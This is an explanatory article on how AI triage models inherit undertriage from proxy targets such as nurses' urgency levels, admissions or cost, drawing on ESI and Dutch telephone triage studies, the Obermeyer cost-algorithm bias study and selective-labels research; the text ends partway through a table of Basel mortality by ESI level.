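# Proxy targets in AI triage: what studies of undertriage show about misleading signals of urgency

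## Triage, undertriage and what AI triage systems do

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Emergency departments, ambulance services and telephone advice lines all do it because more people arrive or call than staff can see at once, and the order of arrival is a poor guide to who can safely wait. Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than the illness warrants. Software now does part of this sorting. Nobody can observe at the moment of triage how soon a patient actually needs care, so developers train the software on proxies, such as the urgency level a nurse assigned or whether the hospital admitted the patient. If a proxy doesn't match how soon patients need care, some who need it soon will look as though they can wait.

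Sorting patients by medical need alone is a fairly new idea. Armies had always sorted their wounded, but in the 1790s the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey began treating the most dangerously hurt first, "without regard to rank or distinction" (Basu, 2026, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*). Hospitals later wrote this principle into triage scales, which are fixed sets of urgency levels with rules for assigning them. The dominant scale in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. It runs from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, estimate that over 70% of US emergency departments use it, while the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives 94%.

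### How a nurse assigns an ESI level

The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order, and the sickest patients need only the first or second.

At point A the nurse decides whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention immediately. Someone who is unresponsive, in anaphylaxis or struggling to move air gets level 1. Only treatments count as lifesaving interventions, not diagnostic tests, so a stable patient with signs of a stroke moves on to point B even though they need a brain scan quickly.

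Point B is for patients who could easily get worse. The stroke patient gets level 2, as do a stable patient with chest pain that might be a heart attack, a chemotherapy patient with a fever, and anyone newly confused. Severe pain or distress can also qualify, but this takes some judgement, and a pain rating of 7 out of 10 or higher doesn't automatically put a patient in level 2. Under the handbook's rules, a patient with a broken limb and pain of 10 out of 10 can wait, with ice and painkillers, if nerves and blood supply are intact, but a patient in a sickle cell crisis should not wait.

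The remaining patients are presumably stable, and at point C the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource each visit will use. Patients who need two or more get level 3, those who need one get level 4, and those who need none get level 5. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource because both are laboratory work, but a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a throat culture gets level 4, and a patient who has lost an inhaler and needs only a prescription gets level 5.

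At point D, the nurse checks that result against the vital signs. For an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% should make the nurse reconsider it. One of the handbook's worked cases is a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. Her complaint alone would put her at level 3, but her heart rate of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50 could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse should move her to level 2. Another patient with abdominal pain has a heart rate of 102 but otherwise normal vital signs, and she stays at level 3.

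ESI levels 1 and 2 reflect danger, while levels 3 to 5 mostly reflect expected workload. Unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, ESI does not tie each level to a maximum wait for a doctor. The Emergency Nurses Association describes triage as a "proxy measure of physiologic stability and risk for deterioration". It also warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to assign levels by how many beds are free. A model trained on recorded ESI levels therefore learns from an imperfect measure of urgency.

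### Triage by telephone

A nurse on the telephone cannot see that a patient is grey and sweating, and has no vital signs to check the decision against at the end. Often the nurse is not talking to the patient. Erkelens, Rutten and colleagues (2020) listened to recordings of 1,269 Dutch calls about possible strokes in *Accuracy of telephone triage in patients suspected of transient ischaemic attack*, and someone other than the patient had made about three quarters of them.

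The consequences of a telephone triage decision depend on the health system. *Development and internal validation of a diagnostic prediction model for life-threatening events* explains that Dutch patients must telephone a primary care service before going to an emergency department outside office hours, unless the situation seems bad enough to call an ambulance directly. A low urgency rating on the telephone can therefore keep a patient from going to the hospital at all.

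To make up for what the nurse cannot see, most services use a scripted decision tool. The Dutch one is the Netherlands Triage Standard, and it works like this:

1. The nurse checks airway, breathing, circulation and disability (roughly, whether the patient is alert and neurologically intact). If there is an immediate threat to life, an ambulance goes out at once.
2. Otherwise the nurse picks one of 56 main complaints, such as "neurological deficit" or "dizziness".
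3. Each complaint opens its own ordered set of questions. *Accuracy of urgency allocation in patients with shortness of breath* puts the usual number at about five.
4. From the answers the tool generates an urgency level. U0 and U1 mean an ambulance, immediately or within 15 minutes. U2 means that a doctor should see the patient within an hour, U3 within three hours and U4 within a day. U5 means telephone advice only.
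5. The nurse may overrule the level, up or down, often after asking the supervising doctor.

According to the review *Aspects of triage for infants*, the rules come from expert consensus, not from data on what happened to past callers. Step 2 also matters a lot because the complaint determines the questions that follow. The reasons for overruling are not all medical. *Performance of the Dutch Triage standard in managing fever in children* mentions a busy schedule at the care centre as well as nurses' instincts.

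Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2022) found in their review, *Service use, clinical outcomes and user experience associated with urgent care services*, that call handlers without clinical training work through the telephone triage script in England and Scotland, while most other countries rely mainly on nurses. The call may end with advice to go to an emergency department, see a general practitioner or manage at home.

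### Counting the two errors

Overtriage, the opposite of undertriage, is assigning a patient a higher urgency than their true urgency. To illustrate the usual measures, suppose 1,000 people call a telephone line and 100 of them are truly urgent cases.

| | Given high urgency | Given low urgency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent | 80 | 20 (undertriage) | 100 |
| Not truly urgent | 270 (overtriage) | 630 | 900 |
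| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients who get a high urgency rating, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients who get a low urgency rating, here 630 of 900, or 70%.

The undertriage rate depends heavily on the denominator. The same 20 missed callers are 20% of the urgent patients but only 2% of all callers, so a service can look safer by quoting the second number. Real figures differ in the same way. Sax and colleagues counted undertriage in 3.3% of all visits, yet ESI had a sensitivity of only 66% for critically ill patients. Because no record contains a patient's true urgency, a real study also has to fill in the rows of the table using a substitute, such as a later diagnosis or an expert panel's verdict. This substitute is called the reference standard, and the error rates are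 only as good as that choice.

Reducing missed urgent cases usually increases false alarms, and vice versa. For example, the telephone line might score each caller's risk from 0 to 100 and give a high urgency to everyone above 50. Some heart attacks feel like indigestion, so some urgent callers would score below 50, along with people who do have indigestion. Lowering the cut-off to 30 might catch 92 of the 100 urgent callers instead of 80, but it might also give a high urgency to 450 of the 900 others instead of 270. That is 12 fewer misses and 180 more false alarms, each of which takes up an appointment or an ambulance that another patient may need. Moving the cut-off cannot avoid this trade-off. Better information, such as an electrocardiogram, can reduce both errors because it distinguishes some of the heart attacks from indigestion.

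Dutch nurses make a similar trade-off when they overrule the script. In the stroke calls, Erkelens and colleagues found that the tool's own urgency levels had a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 48% for strokes and other life-threatening events. After the nurses' changes, two thirds of which raised the urgency, sensitivity rose to 86% and specificity fell to 40%. The researchers discount the fall because the confidence intervals overlap. That seems generous, because overlap is a weak test when both figures come from the same callers. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) modelled AI triage in emergency departments using assumed thresholds and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits, though no hospital has observed these changes.

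### AI triage systems in 2026

The most established kind of AI triage system calculates a risk score to support the emergency department nurse. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, TriageGO. It uses information the nurse already records, which includes age, sex, how the patient arrived, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. From this it estimates the probability of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and admission to hospital. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. It assigns other patients to levels 3 to 5 based on their probability of admission. Within seconds the nurse sees the recommended level with a short explanation, and is free to ignore it. This description is not independent of the product, because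 Scott Levin founded the company that formed around TriageGO, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department*.

Other software analyses emergency calls as they happen. It has access to the caller's words and potentially to the sound of the voice, and its output influences what the call-taker does next or where the call goes. *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Seattle Fire Department has run software from the Copenhagen company Corti on all its 911 medical calls since December 2023, and that some callers go to a nurse line in Texas. The city had not told the public about the system or reviewed it under its surveillance ordinance. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that a 2019 memo had warned of bias by accent, disability and race. The memo was a prediction made years before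 the software was used on live calls, but bias of this kind is a real concern for any system that works from speech.

It is hard to say how common this is. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of US 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. That figure includes centres that are only considering a tool, and the 740 professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine jobs like transcription and translation. Some services let software talk to the patient. Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. That fall measures nurses' workload and doesn't show whether the calls that no longer went straight to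 a nurse were the safe ones.

A third use is sorting written messages. Many US patients write to their clinic through an online portal, and Basu counts these portals among the places where software increasingly estimates urgency. The software uses the text of the message, perhaps with details from the patient's record, to assign a priority label or a place in the queue, which can determine how soon a clinician reads the message. There is no conversation at that point, so a patient who leaves out the important symptom may not be asked about it.

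People consult consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT before they have contacted any service. A chatbot works from whatever the user types. It may ask questions, but it doesn't have to start with a mandatory check, as the Dutch script does. It gives advice in ordinary prose, such as to call an ambulance or see a doctor this week, so researchers must translate that advice into an urgency level before they can count errors. Ashour and El-Banna found that older symptom checkers, which lead the user through a questionnaire, generally favour sensitivity over specificity, but this may not be true of chatbots.

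### What a model predicts and what it reads

Discussions of AI triage systems often confuse proxy targets with urgency cues. A proxy target is the measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of true urgency. An urgency cue is a feature of a patient's voice or words, such as distress, tone or phrasing, that the model takes as input and uses as a sign of urgency.

TriageGO has three proxy targets and almost no urgency cues. Its inputs are mostly measurements and facts from the record, and the patient's own account enters only through the complaint that the nurse records. If a developer trained a second model to predict one of the same outcomes, hospital admission, from recordings of emergency calls, a trembling voice or a fluent description could affect its predictions. If the developer then replaced admission with the urgency level that the call-taker chose, the model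 would have a different target but the same cues.

A triage model can predict the wrong outcome or respond to misleading cues, and these faults can occur separately. Some patients arrive at ESI level 1 with severe low blood sugar or anaphylaxis, recover after treatment and go home the same day. A model that predicts admission rates them as less urgent, and correcting how it responds to voices or wording won't fix that. A model that gives a calm caller with crushing chest pain a lower urgency than a frantic one has the second fault. A paired-edit test, which gives the model the same case twice with one detail changed, can expose this second fault. It can easily miss the first, since a model may give the calm and the frantic caller identical scores and still be predicting the wrong outcome.

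In practice the two can also overlap. Severe distress is one of the grounds for ESI level 2, so when developers use nurses' levels as the label (the recorded value a model learns to reproduce for each past case), the model partly learns to reproduce nurses' reactions to distress. If developers hire people to rate how distressed each caller sounds and train the model on those ratings, the cue itself becomes the target.

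## How a stand-in for urgency carries undertriage into a model

A developer training a triage model can choose from at least eight proxy targets, any of which can differ from true urgency. Some record a person's judgement and others record what happened to the patient afterwards.

| Proxy target | How it can differ from true urgency |
|---|---|
| Nurse's urgency level | The nurse misjudges the patient, or picks a level to suit the number of free beds |
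| Expert rating | The experts know only what the nurse wrote down |
| Resources used, or their cost | Some patients get less care than others who are equally ill |
| Hospital admission | An urgent patient recovers after treatment and goes home, while a frail patient with a minor illness stays in |
| Intensive care or death | Fast treatment can prevent both, and some deaths come however fast the care |
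| Another algorithm's output | The new model repeats the old one's mistakes |
| Caller's own worry | People may overlook a dangerous symptom or fear a harmless one |
| Distress rated from voice or text | Raters judge how someone sounds, and that person is often not the patient |

Nurses' levels are the easiest to get because departments already record them, but each is one person's quick judgement. Errors in them can distort comparisons between models as well as training. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, tested language models on three sets of cases: US hospital records with the triage nurse's original level, Korean records that three experts had re-rated in hindsight, and worked cases from the ESI handbook. Telling a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the handbook cases from 79% to 81% and made no real difference on the Korean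 records, but lowered it on the US records from 57% to 51%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the nurses' levels partly explain the drop. The US records also contain less clinical information, which could explain some of it. Either way, a developer testing only against nurses' levels would have concluded that step-by-step reasoning makes triage worse.

One fix is to have experts correct the triage levels before training. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) describes doing this for KATE, a model from the company Mednition, which also funded the study. Three emergency clinicians re-read 19,652 triage records and changed the level in 59% of them. On a separate random sample of 729 records, KATE matched the clinicians' agreed level 75.9% of the time, and the nurses matched it 59.8% of the time.

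The weak point is that the team chose which records to re-read by looking for disagreements between KATE's prediction and the nurse's level. If nurses consistently underrate some kind of patient, a model trained on their levels will probably do the same, and nobody will re-read the record. So the procedure is good at finding a nurse's occasional slips but tends to leave errors that nurses share uncorrected. The random test sample doesn't have this flaw, although the clinicians still judged it from the nurses' notes, not from what later happened to the patients.

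Triage is meant to estimate how much a patient would suffer by waiting, but outcomes such as admission show how the patient did after whatever care they got, when they got it. Tal calls this kind of mismatch "target specification bias". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising the argument, says the bias persists because machine learning habitually defines accuracy as agreement with the labels. Outcomes also reflect access to care. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) points out that insurance, earlier emergency visits, access to primary care and unstable housing can all help predict a patient's path through the health system, and can reflect inequality as well as illness.

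A developer can avoid collecting judgements or outcomes by training a model on an existing tool's output. The new model then repeats the tool's misses. For example, a perfect copy of the Dutch script would have missed 28% of the life-threatening events in the stroke calls.

Experts' ratings are not always better than patients' own reports. Tradeoffs' *This Algorithm Can Help Docs Better ID Pain in Black Patients* (2021) describes a model that Emma Pierson and colleagues trained to predict, from knee X-rays, how much pain patients reported. The model was far more accurate about Black patients' pain than radiologists' current assessments. But a caller's worry is at best indirect evidence of urgency, whereas a patient's report of pain is close to direct evidence of it.

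### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a proxy target going wrong comes from outside triage. US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and they use commercial software to decide whom to offer a place. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used product and compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and the software prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

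At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function. Yet the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to barriers such as transport, work and child care, and to how Black patients and the health system interact. They write that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

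"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" used a simulation to estimate the effect of the bias. The simulation took the 97th-percentile cutoff and replaced healthier White patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

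The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. All three models predicted one another's outcomes reasonably well, so it was hard to tell from the usual performance measures that the choice of target mattered. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and got the same result. Switching to a target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

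Doctors had the final say on most places in the programme, much as a triage nurse can overrule the software, but they corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that this share would have been 18.3% if doctors had used only the score, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

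The count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy. Patients who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so the real gap in health may be larger than the one in the study. The programme also plans care for a year, while triage decides on care for the next hour, so the study's numbers don't apply to triage, although the mechanism does.

### What a perfect copy of the label misses

The general result takes one line of algebra. For each patient, let U = 1 if the patient is truly urgent, L = 1 if the label is high urgency, and M = 1 if the model gives high urgency. The model's miss rate in group g is the probability that M = 0 given that U = 1. A model that reproduces its label perfectly has M = L for every patient, so

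P(M = 0 | U = 1, g) = P(L = 0 | U = 1, g).

In each group, the model's miss rate equals the share of truly urgent patients whom the label marks as non-urgent. To see how this affects a test, suppose two groups each have 1,000 callers, 100 of them truly urgent. Suppose also that the label marks 90 of the truly urgent callers as urgent in group A and 60 in group B, along with 200 of the 900 other callers in each group.

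| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent callers | 100 | 100 |
| Urgent callers the label catches | 90 | 60 |
| Urgent callers the model catches | 90 | 60 |
| True miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Callers with a high-urgency label | 290 | 260 |
| Of these, the model gives high urgency to | 290 | 260 |
| Miss rate measured against the label | 0% | 0% |

The developer tests the model on held-out labelled calls and finds perfect sensitivity and specificity in both groups, as does an auditor who breaks the results down by group. The only visible difference is that the model rates 29% of group A and 26% of group B as high urgency, which would be appropriate if group B were a little healthier. More training data of the same kind won't help, because the model already matches the label.

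The test also penalises improvement. Suppose a second model finds 20 of the 40 urgent callers whom the label misses in group B and otherwise copies the label. Its true miss rate in that group is 20% instead of 40%. But the test counts those 20 callers as false alarms, so the model's agreement with the label is 98% instead of 100%. A developer who chooses the model with the best test score will therefore choose the one that misses more urgent callers.

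Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) warned of this before the cost study in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, arguing that health records measure both the inputs and the outcome imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify mistakes in human judgement. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) add that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. In the example, it is hard to detect because the data that developers use for testing contain no evidence of the error.

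*To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, a Brookings article from Obermeyer's group, recommends running two checks in every group of patients. An auditor compares the model's scores first with the variable it predicts, and then with the "ideal target", the quantity the developer really cares about. The cost algorithm passed the first check and failed the second. For triage, the article is too optimistic in describing the second check as no harder than drawing a graph, because nobody records the ideal target and the auditor first has to construct a reference standard.

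In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) want researchers to model the causes of the gap as well. A causal model of the cost case would include access to care as an unobserved cause of spending, and researchers could ask how much the predictions depend on it. Kusner and Loftus concede that many causal models usually fit the same data, so the answer depends on experiments and expert assumptions about what causes what.

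### Random errors and errors tied to a group

A real model estimates from the inputs how likely a patient is to have a high-urgency label, rather than copying each label, and rates everyone above some cut-off as high urgency. It could reproduce the labels perfectly only if the inputs predicted exactly which patients the label misses. The label's effect on the model therefore depends heavily on whether its errors follow a pattern.

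Suppose all 100 urgent callers in each group describe the same recognisable symptoms, and nobody else does. In group A, the nurses overlook 10 of them for reasons that leave no trace in the record, such as a bad line or a tired nurse. The model learns from the nurses' labels that callers with these symptoms have a 90% chance of being labelled high-urgency. With a 50% cut-off, it rates all 100 as high-urgency, and so does better than the nurses. Given enough records, random errors like these mostly cancel out.

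In group B the nurses miss 40 of the 100 urgent callers. If the model can tell the groups apart, it gives all 100 a score of 60%. A cut-off of 50% still catches them all, but a service short of ambulances might set the cut-off at 70%, which would catch everyone in group A and nobody in group B. That increase from 40% missed to 100% is the kind of magnification Mullainathan and Obermeyer had in mind. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it gives all 200 callers a score of 75% and catches them at either cut-off.

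Hiding which group a patient belongs to sometimes keeps a model from learning to undertriage that group. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to reproduce the triage levels that nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital had assigned. They gave it pairs of records that differed only in the patient's sex. The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level, and in a US data set the difference was 2.2 points. When they retrained the model on records without any sign of the patient's sex, the gap disappeared.

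The effect in Bordeaux averages about a hundredth of a triage level, which is unlikely to matter for any one patient. Some of it might come from the language model's earlier training. But Guerra-Adames and colleagues observe that the pattern varied with whether nurse and patient were of the same sex, which suggests that the model learned at least some of it from the hospital's records.

The cost algorithm did not use race as an input, but its bias was still large because the insurance claims already reflected who had received less care. Other inputs can have a similar effect. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, found that White patients were more likely than Black patients at the same triage level to arrive by ambulance, and that a language model rated patients as more urgent when their description mentioned an ambulance.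 My one reservation about the second finding is that the added sentence said the patient arrived by ambulance "after experiencing delays in obtaining transportation", so the model may have reacted to the delay.

Removing patients' group from the data also fails to prevent undertriage when nurses' errors depend on the symptoms. If nurses underrate the urgency of heart attacks that feel like indigestion, and such heart attacks are more common in one group, the model will learn to underrate indigestion. The developer can't delete the symptoms, because the model needs them to triage patients.

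### Patients whose outcome nobody records

A nurse might mistake a caller's heart attack for indigestion and tell the caller to stay at home. If the caller recovers without seeing a doctor, the heart attack is never recorded. A developer training a model on diagnoses can leave the call out, so that the model learns only from people whom nurses took seriously, or can wrongly label it "no heart attack". Either way, the training data lacks correctly labelled examples of such undertriaged patients, who matter most here.

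Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier human decision affects whether an outcome appears in the data. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it for machine learning in 2017, and medical statisticians had studied a closely related problem, verification bias, decades earlier. The problem is worst where people's decisions are most consistent. If nurses always send a certain kind of caller home, no such caller appears among the labelled cases, so any prediction the model makes for them is extrapolation, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains.

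Selective labels can make a model rank patients worse than guessing would. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test for blocked arteries, to predict whether doctors then opened or bypassed an artery. A model's score was the chance that it ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who doesn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Among catheterised patients, the models scored 0.74 to 0.77. Among emergency patients for whom doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting a major cardiac event within 30 days.

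This happens because doctors seldom catheterise a patient with a normal-looking ECG unless something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. The testing rates in the researchers' simulation make it concrete. Take 1,000 patients with a normal-looking ECG, and suppose that 100 of them have a form of the disease that an ECG doesn't show. Doctors test about 82 of those 100, because of the other signs, and only about 122 of the remaining 900. So 40% of the tested patients have the hidden disease, against 2% of the untested. When the ECG looks worrying, doctors test 90% of patients regardless of other signs. Adding the simulation's rates of visible disease gives these totals:

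| | Ill, among tested patients | Ill, among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking ECG | 43% | 7% |
| Worrying ECG | 42% | 42% |

A model trained only on tested patients predicts a slightly higher risk for patients with a normal ECG than for those with a worrying one. Among untested patients, who might still need help, those with a worrying ECG have nearly six times the risk of those with a normal one.

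The two sets of scores measure different outcomes, since nobody knows which of the untested patients had blocked arteries, and some cardiac events are unrelated to a missed heart attack. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71, while one trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. The same could happen with telephone calls. If nurses refer calm callers only when their story is alarming, the calm callers who reach hospital will often be seriously ill, and a model trained on hospital diagnoses could learn that calm is a danger sign.

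*Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) reports that training only on tested patients is common in healthcare. It proposes including untested patients and using outside knowledge, such as how common the disease is in the whole population, to rule out implausible predictions about them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients whose treatment determined whether anyone could observe a recovery. Experts estimate what would otherwise have happened, and the model's results on these uncertain cases are kept separate from the rest. Both methods replace missing facts with assumptions, but they make those assumptions explicit.

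### When a model's decisions become its data

Once a service uses a model, the model's decisions affect the records that developers use to train the next version. An undertriaged patient waits longer and may get fewer tests. If nobody finds the illness, the low rating will look correct in the record.

A correct high rating can also make the training data misleading. Suppose a model flags a patient with early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prompt treatment keeps the patient out of intensive care. If the target is intensive care or death, that patient counts as a false alarm, and the next version learns to rate similar patients lower. Obermeyer and colleagues had to consider a related problem. If the extra-help programme had improved the health of the patients the algorithm selected, they could not easily have used health to check the algorithm's scores, so they ran several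 experiments to rule out a large effect of the programme.

A model's recommendations can also influence the triage levels nurses assign. A nurse who sees a recommended level on the screen, as TriageGO's users do, may simply accept it. If developers later use that nurse's levels as labels, they are partly training on their own model's output. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* warns that a recording error can spread through a system that learns continuously from live records, and *Evaluating the Impact and Potential Impact of Machine Learning* notes that a model may drift as new data arrive, so evaluation must continue. Both papers argue from how such systems work, and neither measures the effect in a triage service.

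Feedback doesn't have to make things worse. In group B, the nurses caught 60 of 100 urgent callers. Suppose 15 of the 40 they missed later go to a hospital and get the right diagnosis. A label based on diagnoses would then identify 75 urgent callers, and a model that learned it perfectly would do better than the nurses. If no later record shows that any of the 40 were urgent, the model would stay at 60 however often the developer retrained it.

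### When a model can correct human error

Whether a patient died or needed emergency surgery is still much less a matter of opinion than whether they looked ill, and a model trained on such outcomes can find patients whom people underrate, so none of this makes nurses' ratings the safer target. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) give the best evidence for this in *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They trained a model to predict which emergency patients would be found to have a heart attack if tested, and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many low-risk patients and failed to test many high-risk ones. The doctors seemed to use too simple a picture of risk and to give too much weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

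This model also learned from tested patients, so it could have gone wrong as the ECG models did. But the researchers looked at what happened next before treating its disagreements with doctors as errors. In slides for the US economics institute NBER, they stress that the algorithm is not the "arbiter of truth", because a doctor can see things that the record leaves out. They used the test result for tested patients and looked for later signs of a missed heart attack in untested ones. As a further check, they used natural variation in how readily staff on different shifts ordered tests.

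The argument for predicting outcomes therefore holds when the outcome data can capture patients who were sent home and the inputs contain enough information to predict the outcome. Stroke nearly meets the first condition. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) used later records to identify strokes in Florida patients, even when the first doctor had missed them. It found that doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained only on the first visit's diagnoses would have learned from the patients with missed strokes as if they were healthy.

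Outcomes must also mean the same thing in every group. Admission often doesn't when insurance or a shortage of beds affects who is admitted. Death within a few days is harder to dispute, but it is rare and misses everyone whom fast treatment saved. A developer can combine several outcomes, as TriageGO does, so that one covers some of the patients another misses, but most outcomes will still miss patients who never get any care.

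Obermeyer's group also argues in the Brookings article that a biased algorithm may be easier to fix than a biased human. The cost algorithm supports this, since its maker removed most of the measured bias by changing only the label. But neither the maker nor the health systems that bought the algorithm had noticed the bias before outside researchers compared its scores with patients' health.

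## Emergency department triage checked against what patients later needed

Emergency departments are a good place to compare urgency levels with patients' health, because the hospital that assigns the level usually also records the tests, drugs and admissions that follow. *Pediatric emergency triage systems* lists several possible reference standards: death, admission, intensive care, cost, length of stay, the use of staff and equipment, and standards that experts draw up. Many studies measure only whether two nurses would give the same patient the same level.

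### Whether nurses agree

Some agreement is luck, particularly when most patients belong at one level. The usual statistic, kappa, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two nurses agree on 70% of patients and would agree on 45% by chance, kappa is (0.70 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or about 0.45. A kappa of 0 means the nurses agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Most triage studies report a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and so comes out higher, as *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters* explains. With five levels and quadratic weights, a common choice, ratings one level apart get 15/16 of the credit for full agreement.

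In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, ten nurses in Saudi Arabia rated written cases on the Canadian five-level scale. The simple kappa between senior and junior nurses was 0.63, and the weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.77, although raw agreement was only 52% to 61%, depending on the level. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objected that the weighted figure hides disagreements of one level, and that too few patients belong at the extremes for large disagreements to affect it. A disagreement of one level can be serious. Hinson, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, point out that patients at ESI levels 1 and 2 get a room immediately, while those at level 3 often wait hours.

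Triage nurses can also agree with one another on ratings that are wrong. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 30 cases from the ESI handbook, translated into German, to 69 triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals. Agreement was good, at 0.78 on a statistic similar to kappa, but only 59.6% of the ratings matched the handbook's answer. For cases at level 1, the most urgent category, 57% of the ratings understated the urgency. All but one of the 69 nurses underrated one of these cases, a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and a fever. Jordi and colleagues doubt that written cases are the best test of a nurse's skill, and a nurse who could see that patient struggling to breathe might well have chosen level 1. Still, a developer who assumed from the high agreement that these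 ratings were accurate training labels would have been wrong.

### Whether risk falls from level to level

A better test is whether patients at more urgent levels turn out to be sicker. The first ESI study, *Reliability and validity of a new five-level triage instrument* (2000), covered 493 patients at two hospitals. Only one of the 12 patients at level 1 went home, and none of the 67 at level 5 needed a hospital bed.

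*The emergency severity index triage algorithm version 2 is reliable and valid* (Eitel, Travers and colleagues, 2003) tested a revised scale at seven emergency departments in three states. Weighted kappa was 0.70 to 0.80 on written cases and 0.69 to 0.87 on 386 real patients. The team also followed 1,042 patients. From level 1 to level 5, the shares admitted to hospital were 83%, 67%, 42%, 8% and 4%, and the shares who died within 60 days were 25%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0%.

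These figures show that the scale separates sicker patients from healthier ones, but they don't give its miss rate. A level can have a low death rate and still contain many of the deaths, simply because so many patients are in it. The results for 6,859 patients in Basel, from *Physicians' Disease Severity Ratings are Non-Inferior to the Emergency Severity Index*, illustrate this:

| ESI level | Patients | Deaths in hospital | Death rate |
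|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 38 | 23.0% |
| 2 | 1,478 | 35 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 2,760 | 31 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2,260 | 1 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 196 | 0 | 0% |

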